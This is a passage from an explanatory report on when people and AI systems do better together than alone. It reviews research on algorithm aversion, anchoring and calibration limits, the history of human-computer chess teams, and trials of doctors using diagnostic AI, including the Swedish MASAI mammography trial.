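The researchers then simulated a better-calibrated person. When the human's first answer and the AI's answer differed, a statistical rule picked whichever was more likely to be right, given the person's confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real participants. Accuracy rose to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the weaker AI, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the real participants.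 Their judgement helped there because they could read the AI's reasoning, which the rule didn't use.

Trusting an AI less can help, because it limits the damage from double counting. The follow-up model shows this for a person who ignores overlap completely. At an overlap of 0.9, an AI must be at least 0.8 times as capable as the person to help someone who trusts it fully, but only 0.6 times as capable to help someone who gives it half weight. Lower trust becomes a disadvantage when the AI is strong. At an overlap of 0.5, the AI alone outperforms the pair once it is 1.41 times as capable as the person if the person gives it half weight, and 1.62 times if they trust it fully.

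People often distrust a system after seeing it make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's future predictions or a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm at work were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it outperform the person.

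This reaction is a serious problem for accurate systems because anyone who uses one long enough will see it fail. If a system is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who checks 20 cases a day will get about one wrong answer a day. If the reviewer remembers the wrong answers better than the right ones, they will override the system too often.

Giving people some control seems to reduce the aversion. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, participants in three studies were paid for accurate forecasts and chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. They were more willing to use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. An organisation could let staff adjust a score within narrow limits, which would limit the harm each adjustment can do. The adjustments might make the forecasts less accurate, but that matters less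 if people would otherwise ignore the algorithm altogether.

### Too much trust, and the pull of a first answer

People can also accept an AI's answer when their own judgement would have been better. In the AI-safety experiment by Shi and colleagues, one task was to decide whether an AI agent's plan was safe. On detailed plans that were unsafe, committees of unassisted raters were right 89.7% of the time. When raters could see candidate answers from an AI model, this fell to 81.2%, while accuracy on safe plans rose. The raters had become more likely to call a plan safe, and mistaking an unsafe plan for a safe one is the more dangerous error.

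The same experiment tested whether a choice of answers would protect people from a wrong one. Raters saw up to three candidates in random order, each with a short reason, and weren't told which one the model ranked first. When the top-ranked candidate was wrong but another was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a listed candidate chose the right one in a test about detecting lies, and 16% in a test about values. Choosing at random among the candidates would have found it at least a third of the time. Raters couldn't have been simply deferring to the model's ranking, because it was hidden. The reasons given for the top-ranked candidate may have been persuasive, or the questions may have led raters and the model to the same mistake. The comparisons between assisted and unassisted raters were, again, only observational.

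Anchoring differs from trust because a starting point can influence people's judgement even when they know it is meaningless. In the best-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

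An AI's draft can serve as a starting point in the same way. Shi and colleagues also divided questions into smaller parts and let the AI fill in the parts it was confident about. Raters could then edit its answers. In one set of cultural knowledge questions, the AI filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly checked answers instead of producing them. Across all the tasks, on questions the AI got wrong when working alone, the committees' accuracy was 21.8% with this help and 36.2% without it. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would excessive trust, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

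Asking people to answer before they see the AI's response prevents them from anchoring on it, but they may then anchor on their own answer. The ChatBench participants answered first, which may partly explain why they moved so little towards the AI's answers.

### Not knowing how good the AI is

To weigh an AI's judgment perfectly against their own, people need to know how reliable the AI is on the task, and they often have no way to find out. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that this uncertainty alone can prevent a fully rational person from gaining by combining the two. Its example is a scientist deciding which experiments to run. She can ask an AI to predict thousands of results and compare its predictions with her own, but she learns which predictions are right only by running the experiments.

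Suppose a person wants to use an AI's predictions in a way that never leaves her worse off than ignoring them, whatever the AI's quality within the range she considers plausible. If she knew its quality, any new information in its predictions would help her. If she doesn't, the benefit depends on whether she and the AI make similar errors. She can always gain by moving a little towards the AI's predictions if they are at least slightly informative and its errors are unrelated to hers or tend to go in the opposite direction.

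If their errors tend to go in the same direction, she can be sure of a gain only when

γ < δ × (share of the variation in her own predictions that is noise)

Here γ is the largest amount of shared error she considers plausible, and δ is the weakest relationship between the AI's predictions and the truth that she considers plausible. The better she is at predicting, the less noise her predictions contain and the harder the condition is to meet. An expert can therefore have good reason to ignore an AI of unknown quality, even if it would have helped her.

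Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96 on a set of questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. The first figure probably overstates how alike the forecasters were. Two forecasters who give an event a 40% and a 45% chance will both be far too low if it happens and far too high if it doesn't, even if they reasoned in different ways.

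The researchers also tried to make the AI's errors less similar to people's by changing its instructions, such as telling it to reason like a contrarian. Only one of 12 attempts produced a negative correlation between the AI's errors and people's. In that case, on the social science experiments, the combined forecasts had about 6% lower error than the human forecasts after statistical correction.

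### Why confidence cannot settle every disagreement

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that the natural solution of letting whoever is more confident decide is not safe in every setting, and neither is any similar rule. The paper considers every fixed rule for turning the probabilities given by a person and an AI into a yes or a no. It assumes that both are calibrated, which means that when either gives a 90% probability, they are right 90% of the time.

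Peng and colleagues call a rule for combining a person's and an AI system's predictions reliable if it is always at least as accurate as the less accurate of the two. This is a very low standard, but they prove that a rule can meet it only by always following the same one, except when the other is completely certain. Any rule that makes real use of both will therefore be less accurate than either alone in some settings.

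In a hypothetical example, two clinics each see 200 patients. The doctor and the AI each give the same probabilities at both clinics, which differ only in how many patients are ill.

| Patients | Doctor's probability of illness | AI's probability of illness | Ill at clinic A | Ill at clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 | 80 |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 0 | 10 |
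| 90 | 40% | 40% | 40 | 30 |

The doctor and the AI are perfectly calibrated at both clinics, and each is 75% accurate. When they disagree, the average of their probabilities is 65%, so a rule that averages them diagnoses illness. So does a rule that follows the more confident one. Both rules are 80% accurate at clinic B but only 70% accurate at clinic A, where they do worse than the doctor or the AI alone. A rule that diagnoses illness only if both put its probability above 50% is 80% accurate at clinic A and 70% accurate at clinic B. The staff can't tell from the probabilities which clinic they are in.

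The proof uses the same idea. If a rule sometimes departs from the doctor's answer and sometimes from the AI's, we can construct a setting in which those departures are mistakes, and adjust the remaining cases so that the doctor and the AI are both still calibrated.

Complete certainty is an exception because a calibrated source that gives a probability of 0% or 100% is never wrong, even when the other source disagrees. Even 99% isn't enough, since the rare errors could all fall in the cases where the two disagree. The theorem therefore supports letting one party make the decisions and the other overrule only obvious mistakes, much like Meehl's example of the professor with the broken leg. But this is safe only if people are always right when they feel certain, and few people are that well calibrated.

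A person and an AI may still do better together than either does alone, but the theorem shows that calibrated probabilities alone can't guarantee it. Peng and colleagues identify independent errors, or data on how the person and the AI perform on the same cases, as things that could provide a guarantee. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) reaches a related result: rules based on confidence can beat both the person and the AI only if the correlation between their errors is below a certain level. This result applies to combining two finished answers, so a discussion in which the person and the AI arrive at a new answer could still do better.

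Independence is hard to arrange when people and AI systems learn from much of the same material, but most organisations can get data on cases that both have judged. If clinic A checked who was right in the 20 disagreements, it would find that none of those patients was ill. It could then diagnose illness only when the doctor and the AI agree, which would raise its accuracy from 70% to 80%.

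## What happened to human-computer teams in chess?

A chess program beat the world champion in 1997, but for roughly another decade a person working with a program could still do better than a program playing alone. That advantage then faded, first in fast games and last in games that allow days for each move.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer won a match against Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion. Kasparov recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, that he hoped for a rematch but IBM shut the project down. In 1998 he tried playing with a computer's help instead, in a match in León, Spain, where each player had a PC running the chess program of his choice. Kasparov called this format "advanced chess". Because both sides had a computer, these matches couldn't show whether a person with a computer would beat a computer alone.

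Eight online freestyle chess tournaments took place between 2005 and 2008. Entrants could use any computers, programs and human helpers they liked, and in most of the tournaments they could also let an engine (a program that chooses chess moves) play by itself. Players call a human-computer team a centaur.

Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three computers to win the first tournament. Their chess ratings were 1685 and 1398, about the level of ordinary club players, yet they beat teams that included grandmasters. Two entries from Hydra, a machine with special chess hardware, failed to reach the quarter-finals. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good method of using computers could beat a strong player with a worse method.

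Engines playing alone did better in the qualifying stages than in the finals. In the sixth tournament, five of the ten finalists were engine-only entries, and an engine running on 32 processors won the qualifier (Nickel, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). It then came sixth in the final (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). Finalists knew whom they would face and could prepare for each opponent's weaknesses.

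*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that a centaur team finished first in every tournament. But the winners had advantages besides human judgement. *Freestyle* (Nickel, 2008) credits all of the first seven champions with strong hardware, good opening libraries and advanced knowledge of engines. Only three had an international master or grandmaster on the team. The organisers also lengthened the games in 2006 to give people more time for analysis, and they banned automatic play by engines from the seventh tournament onwards.

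### Regan's comparison of the moves

Tournament victories depend partly on luck and on the opponents, so in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, compared the quality of the moves. He used Stockfish 4, then a new engine, to analyse 4,374 performances of at least 100 moves each from freestyle tournaments, engine-only events and correspondence championships. He measured how often the moves matched Stockfish's choice and the average size of the errors Stockfish found, with and without an adjustment for how far ahead or behind the player was.

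His most direct comparison was between 850 freestyle performances and 849 by engines alone, all from 2005 to 2008. If the two groups had been equally good, each should have taken about half of the top places. Freestyle performances took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100 when ranked by matching moves, but slightly less than half when ranked by either measure of error.

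The engine-only performances with the smallest errors came from test matches that allowed 120 minutes for the first 40 moves. Freestyle players had at most 110 minutes for as many moves, and often much less, so the engines' advantage on errors may be partly due to extra time. The matching score is also flawed, because it favors play that resembles one engine's. Regan switched from Rybka 3, which he had used in an earlier study, because many freestyle teams had played with older versions of Rybka. His figures suggest that the best teams played at least as well as the best engines of the time, but they don't show that people reduced the number or size of errors.

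### What people added, and how they lost it

The economist Tyler Cowen's Marginal Revolution post *What are humans still good for?* (2013) lists the ways a person could improve on an engine. Freestyle games provide examples of each.

**Choosing between engines.** Early engines had recognisable weaknesses. One might misjudge blocked pawns while another played endgames badly, so a person who knew both could decide which to trust. As engines improved, they disagreed less often, and their disagreements became harder to judge. A program can now make the choice without a person. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* describes how Zahavy and colleagues combined up to ten decision-making systems, starting with DeepMind's AlphaZero and training each for a different strategy. When one approach got stuck, the program turned to another. The combination did better than AlphaZero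 alone, both in play and on puzzles designed to defeat computers. This doesn't prove that the program chooses better than a skilled person would.

Engines tended to repeat their opening moves, so a person could prepare an opening that led to a position the engine handled badly. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how, in 2014, Alcala noticed that an automatic entry had lost with the French Defence and prepared a line against it for his own game. Programs can counter this by varying their openings, and stronger engines handle fewer positions badly.

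**Directing the search.** An engine can't examine every continuation to the end, so it may abandon a winning line too early. A game from 2014 shows how a person could help. Black had a winning queen move that relied on a rook sacrifice, whose benefit came about ten moves later. On a test computer, the engine Houdini took 80 minutes to rate the queen move even slightly above the alternatives, and Stockfish took three minutes. But when someone played the first few moves of the line on the board, Stockfish found the rook sacrifice in about half a minute. The player with Black missed the winning line because he trusted engines that rated the position a draw. Faster search makes such hints less valuable, since the engine finds the same move without them.

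A person could tell an engine to stop thinking about an obvious move and save the time for a difficult one. But people also use time reading the analysis and entering moves, while an engine playing on its own can calculate throughout its opponent's turn.

People also made mistakes. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* lists several games from a 2014 tournament in which someone entered the wrong move, and one in which a player short of time resigned a position that was only slightly worse. A human-computer team had to gain enough from its better decisions to make up for these mistakes.

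### The importance of time per move

A person needs time to compare engines and try out alternatives, so the person's value to the team depends on the speed of the game. In 2007 Viswanathan Anand, the world champion, said that in rapid chess it was already quite difficult to find better moves than the computer's.

Cowen summarised the opinions of players on an online forum in 2013. They thought that people still added value when they had a day for each move. Some believed that people no longer helped at ninety minutes per game, although the best teams had beaten engines at that speed around 2008. They said people had been useless for some time in games lasting 30 or 60 seconds. In a 60-move game, ninety minutes allows 90 seconds per move and one minute allows one second. Cowen called for more systematic tests.

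*The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reported results from a tournament with 30 entrants, each of whom had 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs (human-computer teams) had played 96 games against engines alone. They had won 24, lost 13 and drawn 59, for 56% of the points.

That lead is weaker than it looks, partly because centaurs had White, and so moved first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored about 65% with White and 44% with Black, so with equal numbers of each they would have scored about 54%. Even if the two sides were equally strong, chance would produce a split as uneven as 24 to 13 about one time in ten. Hardware also mattered. A private engine running on unusually powerful computers won 4 games, lost 4 and drew 22 against centaurs.

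The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reported that a centaur (human-computer) team led by Anson Williams won the tournament. Since centaurs made up about 83% of the field, one of them would probably have won even if the humans added nothing to the computers' play.

### The dispute over correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines. If people can still improve on an engine's play in any form of chess, they should be able to in this one.

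Wolff Morrow, then ranked ninth in the United States, told Nastasio (2018), in *Talking modern correspondence chess*, that a player who simply copied an engine might reach a fairly decent rating but would never get to the top. Morrow searched his opponents' old games for openings they hadn't properly tested. He also made the engine examine moves that neither he nor it had considered, and he didn't always play the move it rated highest. He was still using a computer from 2008, which suggests that processing power alone didn't decide results.

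A commenter on the interview asked when anyone had last won a game at the top level, and argued that chess knowledge was largely irrelevant to playing as a centaur. Morrow accepted that draws were becoming more common, and expected that players would soon be able to choose safe openings and never lose.

Recent results are close to that prediction. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) gives the results of the 33rd world championship final, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025. Of its 136 games, 126 were draws. The other ten counted as wins only because one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, died during the event. Ten people shared the title. The federation couldn't find 17 qualified players willing to enter the next final, so that final began with 15.

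*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments now end in draws. In the 2014 freestyle tournament, where games were much faster, about 67% were drawn.

So many draws make the dispute hard to settle. A player who finds a better move than the engine's still gets half a point, the same as someone who copies the engine. Morrow may be right that careful players understand positions better, but that understanding no longer wins games at the top. An engine that drew every game without human help would have equalled the best result anyone achieved over the board in the last completed final.

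A new scoring system might reveal smaller differences. In November 2025, 13 players began a 78-game trial that gives more points in a draw to the side with more pieces or more valuable ones. But all the players use engines, so the trial can't measure what people add unless someone also enters an engine alone.

### A simulated team

Shoresh and Loewenstein used programs to study whether a much weaker player could still help a stronger one. Maia, a program trained on human games to imitate a strong amateur, stood in for the human. Its partner was Leela, an engine that had learned only by playing itself. Neither looked ahead before choosing a move. When they suggested different moves, a "manager" chose between them.

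In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong. The researchers tested each manager in 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish, counting a win as 1 point and a draw as half a point.

| Player or manager | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Managed by another engine, at its best | 0.50 |
| Managed by a program trained to choose between them | 0.54 |
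| Managed by an "oracle" that simulated the rest of the game | 0.80 |

The engine was a worse manager than the trained program, even though it would have scored 0.94 against the same opponent if it had chosen its own moves. The trained program had no access to the two suggested moves, but it had learned which partner tended to do better in which positions. An expert manager may fail because it picks a move that works only if an equally expert player plays the rest of the game.

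The researchers then replaced Leela with stronger versions and used a stronger opponent. Both realistic managers still improved on Leela alone when the gap between the partners was moderate, but neither did when it was larger. The oracle still made large gains by choosing Maia's move in only a few important positions, but only because it could see the opponent's future replies, which no real player can.

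This suggests that a weaker partner can still have some useful ideas long after it has become impossible to tell when to use them. But the experiment involved no people, and freestyle players did more than choose between two suggestions. The gap between humans and engines in real chess is also very large. TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules of the game* puts Stockfish's rating at about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human. With that gap, Carlsen would be expected to score about one point in a hundred games, but the comparison is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines.

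### How long each stage lasted

Estimates of how long people remained useful depend on the speed of the game and the starting date. In the table, the starting date is Deep Blue's victory in 1997.

| Speed | Latest evidence that people helped | Earliest evidence that they didn't | Estimated length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute per game | None | Players' reports by 2013 | Under 16 years |
| 60 to 90 minutes per game | Clear in 2008, weak in 2014 | Players' doubts in 2013 | 11 to 17 years |
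| A day or more per move | Morrow's account in 2018 | World final of 2022–2025 | 21 to 28 years |

Deep Blue was a single, very expensive machine. According to Nastasio, engines clearly overtook the best humans in about 2005. Counting from then, human-computer teams remained useful for 3 to 9 years in games of 60 to 90 minutes and for 13 to 20 years in correspondence chess. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) records a prediction by the writer Gwern that no useful human-machine combination will last more than ten years. Chess fits that limit only in the faster games, and only if the count starts in about 2005.

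Chess may be a poor guide to other work. Its rules never change, every game has a clear result, and a developer can test a new engine in thousands of games at almost no cost. The person and the engine both see the whole board, so the person has no extra information, such as a doctor might have from seeing how a patient looks and behaves. These features make it easier to replace people in chess than in jobs where goals are disputed or mistakes take years to appear. But hobbyists and small companies did much of the work on chess engines, and an industry that spends far more on AI could progress faster than chess did.

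## Do doctors still improve on diagnostic AI?

Doctors can still improve on a diagnostic AI when its confidence is low. Showing them its answer on every case helps much less, and in several experiments the AI alone did as well as or better than doctors who saw its answers. Most of these experiments tested only the interpretation of a scan or a written case, which is one part of a doctor's job.

### Radiologists and chest X-rays

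In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and gave its own probabilities.

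The experiment varied whether radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which CheXpert used. Some radiologists read different patients under each condition. Others read the same patients with and without the AI, which let the researchers see how each radiologist's answers changed.

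Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The results were similar when the researchers defined the correct answer in other ways.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. A statistical rule that combined a radiologist's unassisted answer with the AI's was more accurate than the AI alone, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. But seeing the AI's predictions did not improve their average accuracy, and it made them about 4% slower. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

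After seeing the AI's predictions, the radiologists moved their estimates about 18% closer to them. This improved the estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worsened them when the AI was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The harm came partly from the radiologists treating the AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own, an error called correlation neglect. When the AI put the probability of a condition between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although weighing the two readings perfectly would have lowered them. A prediction of 30% can look like a warning by itself, but it may reassure a radiologist who has already noticed a suspicious shadow, because the AI's estimate is that low despite the shadow.

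The radiologists also gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its proper weight, much like the ChatBench participants. About 48% of them improved with the AI's help. Neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would improve, but *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) found larger gains among radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy.

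Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each X-ray for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs. The choices were the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. They assumed that a radiologist's time cost $10 per patient and varied the cost of missing the condition. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI alone should read almost all of the X-rays. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should read about half of them, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

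The researchers favour this division because having a radiologist and the AI work on the same case was seldom the best option. The AI did better alone than with a radiologist when it was confident, but when it was unsure, radiologists did better than the AI, and seeing its predictions made their judgments worse. If radiologists weighed the AI's predictions perfectly against their own judgment, far more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI's help, so better training could change the conclusion.

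The researchers calculated this division from the experiment's data and didn't test it in a hospital. They also considered one condition at a time, while a radiologist in practice has to look for everything on the X-ray. CheXpert dates from 2019, and a newer system could shift the balance further towards the AI.

### Radiologists in a working hospital system

Doctors may use an AI system differently after two years than in their first few hours with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The data covered more than 100,000 scans of real patients.

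At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. We can't tell which from the rejection rate, because it doesn't show whether the radiologists or the AI were right when they disagreed.

The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, while the time per scan stayed about the same and patient mortality didn't change. The hospital system may therefore have gained capacity without harming patients. But the study didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists made the AI's results better or worse. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them.

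### Doctors and language models

The best-known trial of a language model in diagnosis is now mainly of historical interest. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 26 were attending physicians and 24 were residents, or doctors in training. All could use conventional reference sources, and a randomly chosen group could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

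The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. After statistical adjustment, its lead over the doctors without GPT-4 was 16 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30, so the size of the lead is very uncertain.

The trial didn't test why the doctors failed to benefit. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The last explanation fits an article, summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, that reported that aversion to algorithms appeared in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and was strongest among the most expert people.

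GPT-4 did help doctors with treatment decisions. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes a trial in which 92 doctors answered questions about five written cases, receiving new information in stages. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether a better way of combining clinicians and AI would also help with diagnosis in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave GPT-4 special instructions for collaborating with clinicians, and 70 clinicians used it to work on written cases. Some saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and others saw it afterward.

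The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that clinicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the AI's opinion came first and 82% when it came second. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly higher than either assisted group's score. Clinicians with AI help nearly matched the AI but didn't outperform it. The cases and instructions differed from those in Goh's trial, so the new arrangement may not explain all of the improvement.

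Newer models have also done well on records of real patients. In April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues published a study in *Science* that included 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. The model, which M3 Global Research identifies as OpenAI's o1-preview, worked from the patients' charts. epocrates reports that at triage, when doctors know least about a patient, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the doctors. The researchers called for trials in live care because the model had worked only with text.

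| Study | Cases | Human alone | AI alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Written | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Everett and colleagues | Written | 75% | 87% | 82% to 85% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Charts of real patients | 50% to 55% | 67% | Not tested |

The scores in different rows aren't comparable, because the studies used different cases and scoring methods.

Other comparisons show larger gaps between AI and doctors, but they also don't report how doctors perform with AI. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 model listed the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases, while 20 internal medicine doctors did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. It also describes a Microsoft system that was right about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases. Those doctors couldn't consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so the comparison understates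 what they could do at work.

An AI can also be useful without making doctors more accurate. RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. The model did not improve diagnostic accuracy for rheumatic diseases, but it reduced the time per case.

### Dividing the cases

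A hospital can pass a doctor only the cases the AI is uncertain about, much as Jain and colleagues passed uncertain sentences to human raters. Computer scientists call this learning to defer. More complex versions also predict whether the doctor is likely to do better than the AI on a particular case.

Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and gets 900 right. It is confident about 800 of the scans and unsure about the other 200. Two doctors would each get 880 right if they read all 1,000, but they make their mistakes on different scans.

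| Who reads the scans | Right on the 800 | Right on the 200 | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 760 | 140 | 900 |
| Doctor A alone | 710 | 170 | 880 |
| Doctor B alone | 760 | 120 | 880 |
| AI reads 800, Doctor A reads 200 | 760 | 170 | 930 |
| AI reads 800, Doctor B reads 200 | 760 | 120 | 880 |

The AI gets 140 of the 200 uncertain scans right, so passing them to a doctor helps only if the doctor gets more than 140 right. Doctor A gets 30 more right than the AI and Doctor B gets 20 fewer, even though both doctors are equally accurate overall. A doctor's average accuracy isn't enough to predict whether passing on the scans will help, because scans that are difficult for the AI may be difficult for the doctor too.

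The hospital also has to decide how unsure the AI must be before it sends a scan to a doctor. Lowering this threshold gives the doctor more scans, which improves the results only if the doctor is more accurate than the AI on the extra ones. Doctors may behave differently once they know that every scan they receive is difficult, so the hospital should measure their accuracy under the new arrangement.

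### Testing a division of labour

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ran the kind of test that the chest X-ray study lacked, but on fact-checking rather than diagnosis. Online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and GPT-4o gave a probability for each statement.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and could always see the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the estimate was 50%, which is no help, people were right about 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, people were less accurate than the AI. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain that it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance.

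The researchers used these results to design several arrangements, which they tested on new participants:

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People see the AI's probability for every statement | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest unaided | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

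Sharing every statement worked better than people alone but slightly worse than the AI alone. Dividing the statements worked better than either. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements it passed to them made no significant difference, because a probability near 50% contains little information.

The participants' main mistake was overconfidence in their own knowledge. The researchers estimated that correcting it would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, gave their own evidence roughly the right weight and the AI's far too little. Professionals may know their own abilities better but be less open to outside advice. If so, the two groups would need different training.

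The first-stage results can also be used to predict the effect of a better AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, was 86.4% accurate on these statements when it could search the web. If people saw its probability for each statement and made every decision themselves, the predicted accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division would give people 13.9% of the statements and leave the rest to the AI, for a predicted accuracy of 86.7%.

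At the first-stage pace of about 47 seconds per statement, people would spend nearly two hours on 139 of every 1,000 statements to get about three more right. The researchers didn't test this arrangement, and the prediction assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. The researchers also checked 20 of the new model's apparent errors and blamed 12 on wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

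### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The largest test of dividing work between doctors and AI is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support (*Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, The ASCO Post).

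In the AI group, the system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. According to Lund University, which ran the trial, the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The trial therefore combined division of labour with assistance, so its results can't show how much each contributed.

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% without increasing false alarms, according to Nordic Life Science's *AI*. Standard screening of 1,000 women takes 2,000 readings, two per mammogram. A 44% reduction leaves about 1,120, enough to read every mammogram once and about 120 of them twice.

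Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some tumours would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal mammogram but before the next scheduled one. If the AI had caused radiologists to miss dangerous tumours, there should have been more interval cancers.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's two-year follow-up. According to ecancer, the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, and fewer aggressive or advanced cancers among them. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was no worse than double reading, so it is stronger evidence for that conclusion than for a 12% reduction.

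epocrates reports that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was significantly higher than the 73.8% achieved by double reading. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

These results suggest that radiologists can benefit from AI in a well-designed screening programme, despite the disappointing chest X-ray experiment. MASAI shows that one reader with AI can often replace two readers without it. But a radiologist still read every mammogram and the trial had no AI-alone arm, so we can't conclude from it what would happen if nobody read the low-risk mammograms.

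### The rest of a doctor's work

A written case contains facts that somebody has already collected. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy area on a chest X-ray, which might be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is a likely explanation if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely without one. Someone has to ask about the cough before a doctor or an AI can use that information.

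AI systems may be able to take over some of this questioning. Medical Economics reports that in one comparison covering several specialties, evaluators rated an AI's history-taking favourably 85% of the time, compared with 50% for doctors. The gap was even larger for asking about symptoms across the body.

The diagnosis trials also didn't test physical examination. A model that reads a chart can't press on a painful abdomen to find out where it hurts. The trials didn't test whether a doctor could persuade a frightened patient to have a biopsy or keep taking a medicine with unpleasant side effects, and a correct diagnosis does little good if the patient refuses treatment.

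A doctor who adds nothing to the reading of a scan may still improve the patient's care. The MASAI follow-up's lead author, Jessie Gommers, told AJMC that reducing radiologists' workload with AI could free them for other clinical tasks and might shorten waiting times.

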